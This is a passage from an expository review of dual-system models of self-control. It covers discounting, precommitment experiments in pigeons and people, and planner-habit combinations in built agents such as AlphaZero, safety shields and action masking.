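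This does not follow from model-free learning alone, since cached values eventually include distant harm. System 1 must either discount more steeply or have too little experience. If it discounts more steeply, the two systems don't need separate rewards. Suppose both agree that a doughnut gives a pleasure of 1 now and a harm of 2.2 ten periods later, and that kale gives no pleasure but a benefit of 1.1 ten periods later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per period, the doughnut is worth −0.99 and the kale 0.99. With a factor of 0.6, they are worth 0.99 and 0.01. These are almost exactly the four rewards Peysakhovich started with. If system 1 instead lacks experience, the systems conflict because their estimates differ, and more experience of eating doughnuts would end the conflict.

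*Think, but Not Too Much* (Alós-Ferrer, 2013) builds learning into the model. Either an automatic or a deliberative process can make each decision. The automatic process follows reinforcement, so it favors actions that were rewarded before, while the deliberative process maximizes utility. Willpower is a limited stock, as in Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model. Alós-Ferrer treats a person's way of deciding as the product of a "personal evolution" and shows that this evolution can end in a self-control trap.

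In one trap, the person exercises no self-control although full self-control would be better. In an invented example, someone must resist twice to gain 10 points and loses 2 points each time they resist. Resisting both times yields 6, never resisting yields 0, and resisting only once yields −2. If the person resists each time with probability x, the average result is 10x² − 4x, which falls as x rises from 0 to 0.2. Anyone who starts below 0.2 and adjusts gradually will learn to stop resisting.

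The opposite trap is using too much self-control early on. Someone might have enough willpower for one act of restraint, use it to refuse a biscuit that would do 1 unit of harm, and then give in to a cake that does 6. A good planner would save its willpower for the cake. Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman, in *Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges*, model a person who makes the best use of limited willpower. That person can look weak-willed without being in a trap, because they may give in to one urge in order to control another.

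Cho and Rubinchik, in *Contemplation vs. Intuition*, show how both too much and too little control can come from a single learning rule. Their agent has a control unit that remembers how well impulse and thought have done. For familiar problems, it uses thought if

I < h + C

where I is the remembered payoff from impulse, C is the remembered payoff from thought minus its cost, and h is the agent's inborn tendency to inhibit impulses. The memory of whichever unit is idle fades towards 0.

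Suppose that almost all problems are familiar, success has a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1, thought always succeeds but reduces the reward by 0.5, and h is 0.1. An agent that has always relied on thought remembers a reward of about 0.5 for thought and almost none for impulse. With h added to thought, it compares 0.6 for thought with 0 for impulse and keeps thinking, even if impulse would succeed 90% of the time and average 0.8. If impulse succeeds only 60% of the time, it averages 0.2. An agent used to acting on impulse compares that 0.2 with 0.1 for thought and continues acting on impulse, although thought would average more than twice as much. This holds only if its memory is long enough to smooth out runs of bad luck.

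In these examples the agent goes wrong because it never collects the evidence that would correct it, much as the driver's habit is not updated when a road closes. This fault differs from having a system that favors doughnuts. In Alós-Ferrer's model, the automatic process could have either fault, depending on whether only immediate pleasure reinforces it or later results do too.

The traps also depend on the assumption that willpower runs out. *Dynamics of self-control* assumes instead that repeated restraint weakens the automatic pull of immediate rewards. On that assumption, refusing the biscuit would make the cake easier to refuse on later occasions.

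### Whose reward is the agent's own?

Peysakhovich considers it an advantage of two-system models that economists can use them to judge whether an intervention helps someone. With hyperbolic discounting, they first have to decide which day's self to care about. But he adds the condition that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones. Economists therefore still have to choose whose preferences count, but they choose between the two systems instead of between today's self and tomorrow's.

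This choice can change whether an intervention counts as helping the agent. Replacing the doughnut with kale raises system 2's reward by 2 and lowers system 1's by 1, so it makes the agent worse off if system 1's reward deserves more than twice the weight of system 2's. The parameter ψ does not determine these weights, because it measures how hard restraint is, not how much system 1 matters. Anyone who still took V₂ + 5V₁ to be the agent's real interest would have to agree with the observer who thought the dieter liked doughnuts.

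Fudenberg and Levine have a better reason to side with their long-run self, because it shares the short-run self's pleasures. Peysakhovich's system 2 might also share system 1's pleasures, as it does when the two systems have the same reward and differ in discounting. But a reward of −1 for the doughnut could also mean that system 2's reward counts only the diet and not the taste. In that case, siding with system 2 leaves out something the person enjoys.

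People do not all side with their deliberate selves. In *True to which self?*, Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer (2019) ran 11 studies with 3,264 participants and found that the more people relied on reason rather than feelings, the more satisfied they were with resisting a temptation. A University of Cologne summary reports that those who relied more on feelings were more satisfied after giving in. The difference came from whether people felt true to themselves. Someone can be satisfied with a choice that harms them, but these results still make it hard to defend system 2 by claiming that everyone identifies with it.

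Jimenez-Gomez (2023), in *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, goes further and argues that self-control could have evolved to make people act against their own interests. In his model, evolution is like an employer that has to work through the two systems to get the best result for itself. System 2 has information that evolution lacks, but its utility cannot depend on everything that matters. Evolution gets close to its best result by biasing system 2's utility and limiting its self-control. The model shows only that this could happen. If it did, system 2's reward would partly serve evolution's ends, and a person would have no special reason to treat it as their own.

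Self-control can also serve a goal that the person has judged to be worse. *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) defines self-control as whatever keeps behavior in line with an intention against a competing motive, whether or not the person thinks the intention is good. In an example from Alfred Mele, a youth called Bruce joins a burglary against his better judgment and has to control his fear to go through with it. Koi adds the example of Jenny, an injured athlete who has concluded that it would be best to retire but keeps up her painful training and strict diet by force of will. An assistant that assumed that her self-control served her true goal would help her continue training.

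## Agents that give up an option in advance

Pigeons have given up options in advance in real experiments, whereas Peysakhovich's dieter avoids doughnuts only in a simulation, and the rats in the devaluation experiments were given no way to get rid of the lever. Psychologists call this precommitment or commitment. A learner that has only cached values and never looks ahead can precommit, although doing so looks like the work of a planner that knows its own weaknesses.

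### Pigeons that lock themselves out

In 1972, the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. The birds preferred the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, one key led to the same choice between the two rewards, and the other led only to the larger reward. When T was short, the birds kept the choice open and then took the smaller reward. When T was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger one. Zentall (2021), in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, compares the pigeons to a student who goes to the library to write a term paper before friends or television can get in the way.

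George Ainslie reported a similar experiment in 1974. His pigeons could peck a key whose only effect was to stop them from later pecking another key for an immediate but inferior reward. According to Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography*, only a minority of the birds learned to do this, but they learned it robustly.

These results suggest that a pigeon's preference between the two rewards depends on how far away they are. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested this directly with six pigeons. The larger reward always came 4 seconds after the smaller one would have, and the delay before the smaller one varied from 0 to 12 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the smaller reward did not bring the next trial sooner. As the delay grew, all six birds switched from the smaller reward to the larger. If such reversals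 are this common, most of Ainslie's earlier birds probably had a reason to commit but never learned how to do it.

A commitment can also leave the option in place and attach a penalty to it. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a situation in which taking the smaller reward led to punishment. Some of the birds that chose it occasionally took the smaller reward anyway, which left them worse off than if they had never committed.

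### Why averaging several discount rates can produce commitment

*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) turns the pigeons' problem into a task for simulated learners. The agent starts at a fork. One branch leads, after a delay, to an open state, where the agent can take either a small reward soon or a large reward later. The other leads, after the same delay, to a closed state, where only the large reward is available. An agent precommits if it chooses the closed state at the fork but would usually take the small reward in the open state.

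Suppose the small reward is 10 immediately, the large reward is 20 after four steps, and the fork comes ten steps before either state. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the large reward at 20 × 0.9⁴ = 13.1 when it reaches the open state and takes it, so it has no reason to close off the small one. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the large reward at only 1.25 and takes the small one. At the fork, it multiplies both values by 0.5¹⁰, so the small reward is still worth eight times as much and the agent prefers the open state. This is Strotz's harmony case, and it holds for any constant discount factor.

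Now suppose that both learners belong to one agent, which acts on the average of their values.

| | Small reward | Large reward | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open state, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 | small |
| In the open state, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 13.1 | large |
| In the open state, average | 10 | 7.2 | small |
| At the fork, γ = 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 | small |
| At the fork, γ = 0.9 | 3.49 | 4.58 | large |
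| At the fork, average | 1.75 | 2.29 | large |

In the open state, the agent takes the small reward. At the fork, its average value is therefore 1.75 for the open state and 2.29 for the closed state, so it would give up as much as 0.54 of immediate reward to make the small reward unavailable. Each learner's preferences stay the same throughout, but the impatient learner's values are almost zero at the fork, so the patient learner's values determine the choice.

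The agent doesn't have to predict its later choice, because the cached value of the open state comes from what usually happened there. This depends on how the learners update their values. Under the rule in the driver example, which values each state by its best action, each learner would value the open state as if the agent took the reward that learner values most. Neither learner would then assign a higher value to closing off an option, so the agent would never commit.

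With many learners whose discount factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average comes close to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R after a delay d is worth

R / (1 + k·d)

Here k sets how steeply the agent discounts, and an even spread gives k = 1. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's main simulation had 1,000 learners, a small reward of 10 after one step, a large reward of 50 after 50 steps, and a fork 100 steps earlier. In the open state, the small reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the large one 50/51 = 0.98. The agent chooses options in proportion to their values, so it should take the small reward about five times as often. At the fork, the small reward is worth 0.10 and the large one 0.33. The open state leads mostly to the small reward, so it is worth about 0.14, and the agent should choose the closed state about 2.4 times as often as the open one. The simulated agent preferred the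 small reward by 5.2 to 1 and the closed state by 2.3 to 1.

### Three learners that could not commit

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested three learning models that other researchers had proposed as explanations of hyperbolic discounting. None produced an agent that preferred the closed state while also preferring the small reward.

One of these models treats a long wait as a single step and divides the value that follows by 1 plus the length of the wait. With the rewards from the main simulation, the open state is worth about 4.3 on arrival and the closed state 0.98. The 100-step wait before them divides both values by 101, so the open state is still worth more. The model restarts discounting at each new state, so an earlier wait doesn't affect how it discounts a later one.

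The other two models adjust their discounting by tracking the average reward, either per step or per trial. This produces a hyperbolic curve when a single path leads to a single reward. When the path branches, one average cannot reflect the separate delays to two rewards, and the curve is no longer hyperbolic.

All three models fail because they store only one number for each state. On arrival, the value of the open state lies between the values of the two rewards, and the closed state has the value of the large reward. If the small reward is worth more than the large one then, the open state must be worth more than the closed state. Any rule that turns a higher number into a higher discounted number will preserve that order back to the fork. The parallel model can reverse the order because it stores many values for each state. Two states with the same average value can still lose value at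 different speeds, depending on whether the patient or the impatient learners hold most of that value.

This is a good argument against a learner whose only information is a single value per state, but it doesn't show that pigeons have many learners in parallel. A bird could instead keep track of the time until each reward, or look ahead. Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite a brain-imaging study in which different parts of the striatum followed different discount rates, as parallel learning would require. Other researchers have found activity that follows a single hyperbolic value. But a scanner averages over many neurons, so it could make a mixture of exponential curves look like one hyperbola.

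### Who should commit, and when

The simulations reproduce Rachlin and Green's finding that commitment becomes more likely as the notice gets longer. With the rewards from the main simulation, the agent needs a little over ten steps' notice before it favors the closed state.

The effect of impatience depends on how much notice the agent has. These figures come from the hyperbolic formula, with the same rewards and choice rule.

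| Steepness of discounting, k | Takes the small reward in the open state | Commits with 5 steps' notice | Commits with 100 steps' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 49% | 65% |
| 1 | 84% | 40% | 71% |
| 5 | 89% | 37% | 73% |

Agents that discount more steeply commit less when they have little notice, because the small reward already tempts them at the fork. They commit more when they have a lot of notice, because both rewards are then so far off that the extra wait for the large one hardly matters. The same was true of Fudenberg and Levine's partly patient impulsive self.

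Agents commit less often when the temptation is larger, even if its discounted value at the moment of choice is the same. With k = 1, a reward of 20 after three steps is worth 5 in the open state, the same as a reward of 10 after one step. But replacing the smaller temptation with the larger one lowers the rate of commitment with 100 steps' notice from 71% to 61%. Kurth-Nelson and Redish infer that commitment should work best against small, quick rewards such as cigarettes, particularly if the alternative is large and distant, such as a healthy life.

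Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that commitment depends on tiny differences in the discount curve. With k = 5, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 barely changed the curve but removed the preference for commitment. The most patient of the 100 learners had a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 150 steps away keeps 22% of its value. The most patient learner in the larger group had a factor of 0.999, at which the same reward keeps 86%. When they gave just one of the 100 learners a factor of 0.999, the preference for commitment returned.

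Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, apply this model to the measured discount curves of two people with almost the same best-fitting discount rate, k. Suppose each has six days' notice of a choice between $100 at once and $150 a day later. The model predicts that one would mildly prefer the $100 and refuse to commit to the $150, while the other would strongly prefer the $100 and yet commit to the $150. Neither person was actually offered a commitment. If the prediction is right, knowing how impatient someone is will be little help in predicting whether they will commit.

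### Habit alone, or a planner that foresees the habit?

Kurth-Nelson and Redish's 2012 review describes two explanations of precommitment. In one, the reversal happens entirely within the habitual system, as in the parallel model. The agent commits because it has learned that the branch to the closed state has a higher value.

The other explanation attributes the reversal to a change in which system controls the choice. The planner might prefer the large reward at any distance, but when the small reward is close, a Pavlovian response to food adds to the small reward's value and changes the choice. Or the habit might discount more steeply than the planner and take over in the open state, where uncertainty is lower. At the fork, the planner is still in control and can make the small reward unavailable before the other system takes over.

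This second explanation requires both that another system take control and that the planner foresee it, as the driver's planner foresees lapses of attention and Bernheim and Rangel's addict foresees the effect of cues. A planner that expected to stay in control would value the open and closed states equally, because it would plan to take the large reward in either.

In their 2010 paper, Kurth-Nelson and Redish list four ways to tell the explanations apart.

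| Evidence | If habit alone commits | If a planner commits |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting mental task | no effect on commitment | probably less commitment |
| A new situation | no commitment until the agent has experienced the outcomes | commitment possible at once |
| Steep discounters with long notice | more likely to commit | probably less likely to commit |
| Brain regions needed | striatum and other basal ganglia, and the dopamine system | cortex and hippocampus |

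A new situation seems the best test of whether an agent commits through planning or habit, because the agent can't have a cached value before it has any relevant experience. The pigeons in these experiments had many trials to learn from, so their behavior fits the habit explanation but doesn't rule out planning. Comparing steep and shallow discounters is of limited use, because a planner that foresees its own impatience gains more from committing the more impatient it is. It might therefore also commit more, as Bernheim and Rangel's addict does when more sensitive to cues.

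A version of the devaluation test could also help distinguish planning from a cached preference. The small and large rewards would be different foods, and after the animal had learned to commit, experimenters would put it off the small one in a different setting. A planner would realize that the small reward no longer tempted it and would stop making an effort to avoid it. A cached preference for the closed state would persist until the animal had tried the open state again.

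### Men waiting for a better picture

Kurth-Nelson and Redish noted in 2012 that there was no established laboratory test of precommitment in people. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) reported one. The participants were heterosexual men aged 18 to 35, and the rewards were pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear. Each man rated 400 pictures beforehand. On each trial he could see a picture he had rated only slightly above neutral, or wait about 4, 7 or 10 seconds for one he had rated highly. Every trial took 19 seconds and the men knew this, so taking the lesser picture saved no time.

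The trials came in four versions, with 42 trials of each.

| Task | Decision at the start | Is the lesser picture available during the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | none | yes |
| Choice | lesser picture now or better one later | no |
| Precommitment | whether to block the lesser picture | only if he did not block it |
| Opt-out | lesser picture now or better one later | yes |

The researchers analyzed the choices of 58 men in Cambridge and, in a separate brain-imaging study, 20 in Amsterdam. In both groups, men obtained the better picture more often when they could precommit than in the willpower task or the opt-out task (p ≤ 0.003 for each comparison). The advantage over the choice task was clear in Cambridge but not statistically significant in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam result is unsurprising, because someone who chooses the better picture in the choice task can't reverse that decision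 either.

The opt-out task shows why a binding choice helps. The men sometimes decided to wait but then took the lesser picture, particularly when the wait was long. They knew beforehand how long the wait would be, and the lesser picture had been available from the start. They may have been drawn to whatever was immediately available, or they may have found the wait more tedious than they expected.

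Men who gave in more often in the willpower task gained more from the chance to precommit, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. The method exaggerates this relationship because Crockett and colleagues measured the gain as the share of better pictures in the precommitment task minus the average share in the other three tasks, including the willpower task. A man who happened to do badly in the willpower task would therefore seem both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment. Men who nearly always waited also had little room to improve.

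In the scanner, several regions that earlier studies had linked to self-control, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, were more active when the men resisted the available picture. The lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during binding decisions to wait than during nonbinding ones, but showed no detectable response to resisting temptation. During precommitment, its activity became more closely coupled with activity in the regions involved in willpower, especially in the more impulsive men. For the parietal region, the correlation between coupling and impulsivity was 0.90, though a correlation that high from 20 people would probably be lower in a larger sample.

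Crockett and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar cortex bases the decision to commit on how likely willpower is to fail. This favors the explanation in which a planner foresees its own lapses, since other studies link the region to judging one's own performance and comparing possible courses of action. But the scans show only that the region is active during commitment. Showing that commitment depends on it would require disrupting the region and finding that people commit less. More impulsive men also showed more activity in the ventral striatum when they committed, which would fit equally well with a learned value for committing.

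Later work casts doubt on the idea that people precommit because they expect their willpower to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* modelled how 58 people chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one that required waiting, on trials without precommitment. Adding a willpower parameter to the model did not improve its fit to their choices. Willpower estimates based on people's choices (0.49) were about the same as those based on the rewards they ended up with (0.47), whereas the willpower hypothesis implied a difference. The task rarely exhausted anyone's willpower, so it can't show much about people who commit because theirs often fails, but the results do suggest that weak willpower isn't the only reason to commit.

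People also differ in how they commit. Ainslie describes a 1987 study in which college students and jail inmates reported how they controlled their impulses. Those who found personal rules useful tended to have more compulsive traits and relied less on outside help, such as physical devices or promises to others. An experiment that offers only a button for blocking a temptation could miss people who use personal rules.

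### Commitment without foresight

Kurth-Nelson and Redish's parallel learner passes the full-information test, because its parts would still disagree after any amount of experience. They share a reward but discount it at different rates, so their aims differ. However, all of the parts are model-free, so the conflict is between patient and impatient learners within the habit system. If a planner commits to restrain a habit, the test's result depends on whether the habit discounts more steeply than the planner or is merely out of date. A Pavlovian response may never come to agree with the planner, but it is unclear whether such a response has an aim at all.

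The parallel learner passes the control test in an unusual way. All the learners contribute to every decision, but the impatient ones usually prevail when the small reward is near and the patient ones when it is far off. Each man in the opt-out task similarly decided to wait and later decided to stop waiting, but this doesn't show that the two decisions came from separate controllers.

The commitment test depends on what the agent loses by committing. Rachlin and Green's birds gave up a reward that they would otherwise have taken, which a consistent agent would not do. Crockett and colleagues' participants could block the lesser picture without paying anything, so even a man who was sure he would wait lost nothing by blocking it. Charging a few cents to block the picture would have made the choice to commit more informative.

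The parallel learner also passes this test, because it would accept a loss of up to 0.54 in the example with two learners. It has no planner, and its only knowledge of what it will do in the open state is a set of cached values.

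## Game-playing programs and masked learners: planners and habits in built agents

Engineers have built many agents that combine planning with stored estimates. The designer of such an agent chooses what reward each part learns from and how the parts share control, so we have less need to guess at its hidden aims than at a pigeon's. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, uses a habit-like network to guide its planner's search. In shielded and masked learners, a component with some information about the world instead restricts which actions the habit can choose.

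### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It was given only the rules and began with random play. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability, called the prior, and gives the position a value, which estimates the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The network does this without looking ahead, so it resembles a habit with cached values.

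The planner is a search that uses the rules of the game as its model. It runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a new position and uses the network's value for that position. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of move a in the simulations so far, and P(s, a) is the network's prior for that move. The count n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few simulations.

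Suppose the network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1, but every simulation of A returns a value of 0.2 and every simulation of B returns 0.6, so B is better. Suppose also that c is 1, an untried move has a Q of 0, and the first simulation tries A.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| 17 | 17 | 0 | 0.406 | 0.412 |
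| 18 | 17 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.812 |
| 25 | 17 | 8 | 0.450 | 0.656 |
| 100 | 21 | 79 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

The search runs its first 17 simulations on A and only then finds that B is better. AlphaZero chooses its move by the number of visits, so after 100 simulations it would probably play B, even though the network had given B a very low probability.

A program with a good network needs to search much less. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

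### Learning from disagreement

AlphaZero trains its network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log P(s, a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network gave the position, and π(a) is the share of simulations that the search spent on move a. The first term pulls the value towards the result, and the second pulls the priors towards the search's visits. In the example, the second term is 1.84 when the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, and would fall to 0.51 if they matched the search's 0.21 and 0.79.

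AlphaZero is designed so that a planner (its search) trains a habit (its network), an idea that was only a conjecture for brains and dual selves. The program's only reward is z, the final result of the game, and neither the search nor the network discounts it, so when the two disagree, the network learns from the disagreement.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a similar method in which the search is an expert and the network its apprentice. The gap between them limits how much the apprentice can gain from each round of training. But according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves on the network only if the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. If B actually loses and the 0.6 is a mistake, training will at first make the network's priors worse, and its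 values will improve only after the program has lost some games.

### The habit limits what the planner sees

If the network had given B a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and A a prior of 0.99, the search would have tried A 581 times before trying B once. A search of 500 simulations would never try B, so it could not find that B was better, and training on its result would lower B's prior further. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, identify this as a weakness of AlphaZero, whose search can correct the network only about moves it has tried.

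AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the priors so that the search would sometimes explore neglected moves. A later version, Gumbel AlphaZero, instead samples a set of different moves at the start of the search, which helps when there is time for only a few simulations. *PolarZero* (2025) uses Gumbel AlphaZero to design parts of error-correcting codes.

The network softly prunes the search, so the habit narrows the planner's options rather than the reverse. A designer therefore could not easily prune AlphaZero's habit alone. Setting a move's prior to zero would nearly remove it from the planner too, because the move would permanently lose its bonus and the search would try it only if every other move scored below zero.

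Grill and colleagues show that the search's visits approximately maximize

Σ y(a) · Q(s, a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where y(a) is the share of visits that goes to move a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these shares are from the priors. The weight λ is c√N / (m + N), where m is the number of legal moves, so it shrinks as the search continues. With 100 simulations, λ is about 0.098 in the original example and the exact solution is 21% for A and 79% for B, the same as the count in the table. With 10,000 simulations, A's share would fall to about 2%. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the solution as the mix at which all moves have essentially the same score, which is about 0.61 here. When Grill and colleagues used the exact solution in place of visit counts, their program reliably outperformed the original, especially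 with few simulations.

The formula resembles the dual-self model's utility minus a self-control cost, but no part of AlphaZero benefits from playing A. The penalty keeps the program close to the network's policy until the search has enough evidence to override it. The penalty shrinks as the search continues, whereas the diner's self-control cost doesn't fall when the diner thinks longer about the cake.

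### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used a model to restrict a learner's actions. They compute a program, called a shield, in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave. The method treats the task as a game against the environment, and the shield blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation of the rule. The shield doesn't depend on the learner's reward.

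One example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 liters a second. If no water flows out during that time, opening the valve at 94 liters could fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, before any problem is visible.

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so the designer has to decide how training should treat the action the learner chose but did not take.

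Suppose a shield corrects the driver's left turns to right turns. If the resulting reward is credited to the left turn, the cached value of left will rise from 6.75 towards 9, because choosing left now leads home. If the shield were then removed, the driver would go back to the old house. Penalizing the choice of left would train the driver to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this can't guarantee a final policy without unsafe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

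They tested shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a grid world | received penalties for breaking safety rules | received none, and tended to learn faster |
| Simulated car | still crashed at the end of training | never crashed, and learned faster |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | learned about as well | never broke the two safety rules |
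| Water tank | found the best policy | found it considerably sooner |

In the larger grid world, the only learner to find the best path submitted a ranked list of three actions to the shield and received no penalty for corrections. The shields worked well partly because they were built from good models, which in the grid worlds were exact. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for a model as their method's main drawback.

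More recent work tests shields with less certain models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with a shield that allowed only a small risk. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into lava. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. In a second task that involved avoiding an adversary, the unshielded agent never learned an effective strategy.

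*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied shields to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded agents performed equally well, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal behavior in these tests.

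*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers data, without assuming that a model or dataset exists beforehand. This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because an agent that never takes a blocked action can't learn whether blocking it was necessary.

### A shield that plans

A safety shield that only prevents accidents can leave an agent stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) studied this in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They used Dyna-Q, which updates its cached values from both real experience and experience simulated with a model. They trained it in a grid world, then either placed obstacles across its usual path or closed a gate until the third step.

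Their predictive shield checks whether the agent's usual choices will stay safe for the next few steps. If they won't, it makes a temporary copy of the cached values and updates it by simulating the agent's actions and the shield's corrections. The agent then uses the copy to choose its actions. The table gives each agent's average path length relative to the shortest safe path.

| Agent | New obstacles | Closed gate |
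|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | collided | collided |
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with stopping | stuck | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | stuck | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new world | 1.000 | 1.354 |

The simple shield did best at the gate only because waiting was the right strategy there. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been better. Looking further ahead also took longer. In the obstacle world, each step took about 1.8 seconds at horizon 2, compared with 1.2 at horizon 1.

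Unlike the planner in the 2005 model of rats, this one takes into account what will happen to its later choices. But the original cached values never change, so the habit still favors the blocked path and the shield has to correct it on every trip.

### What masked learners don't learn

Action masking is a simpler way to restrict a learner. The learner's network gives each action a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A mask replaces the score of any invalid action with a very large negative number, so the probability of choosing that action is practically zero.

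*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Without a mask, if the agent takes the first action and gets a reward of 1, training raises that action's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each, all multiplied by the learning rate. With the third action masked, the first score rises by 0.67, the second and fourth fall by 0.33 each, and the third doesn't change. The mask stops the agent from taking the action and the network from learning anything about it in that situation, much as closing the old road preserved the driver's mistaken cached value.

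They tested masking in a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. Larger maps have many more invalid actions. A randomly chosen unit is valid about 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% on the largest. The table gives average rewards over four training runs.

| Map size | Trained and tested with a mask | Best result with a penalty instead of a mask | Trained with a mask, tested without |
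|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Agents trained with penalties found almost no reward on the larger maps. Agents trained with a mask kept some of their skill after it was removed, but on the largest map they chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why training without a mask can go so badly. In the survival game Craftax, an agent can descend only when it is on a staircase. Trying to descend anywhere else achieves nothing, so training makes that action less likely. But the network uses many of the same weights in every situation, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent has not yet reached.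 If there are n actions, the probability of descending at a new staircase is at most

e^(−K) / n

where K adds up the effect of all the training steps so far. Craftax has 43 actions, so this probability starts at about 0.023. In their experiment it fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of play, a drop that corresponds to a K of about 5.4. Masking avoids the problem by blocking the action only where it is useless, which keeps it likely where the agent needs it.

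Zabounidis and colleagues' mask-trained agents depended on the mask far more than Huang and Ontañón's did. Without the true mask, the average reward of their most complex network in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents may have depended on the mask less because it covered only part of each action, so they still had some experience of invalid choices. Zabounidis and colleagues fixed the problem by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. An agent that used these predictions instead of the true mask scored 43.2, about the same as an agent trained without a mask, which scored 43.9.

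Masks can encode human expertise as well as the rules of a game, as in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025). This is riskier than masking impossible actions, because if the expert wrongly rules out an action, the learner never tries it and so can't correct the mistake.

### Agents that switch between controllers

A shield intervenes only when an action is unsafe, but some agents have a general rule for choosing between planning and habit. *Curious Meta-Controller* (Hafez, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that plans its next action when its model's predictions are getting better and uses a model-free network when they are getting worse.

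The planner starts from a sequence of actions that the network suggests and adjusts it to increase the predicted reward. The network then learns from the results. In simulated robot reaching and grasping tasks, standard learning methods learned from less experience and performed better with this switch added. But improvement is an odd measure of whether to trust a model, because a model that was already accurate would have little left to improve, and the rule would not particularly favor the planner.

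Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, propose an agent that combines a model-free learner, a model-based learner, and a Pavlovian learner that attaches good or bad values to cues. The agent arbitrates between the first two based on their recent prediction errors, as in Lee and colleagues' account of the brain. The Pavlovian learner then adds a bias for or against particular actions. The bias has to differ between actions, because adding the same amount to all of them would leave their probabilities unchanged.

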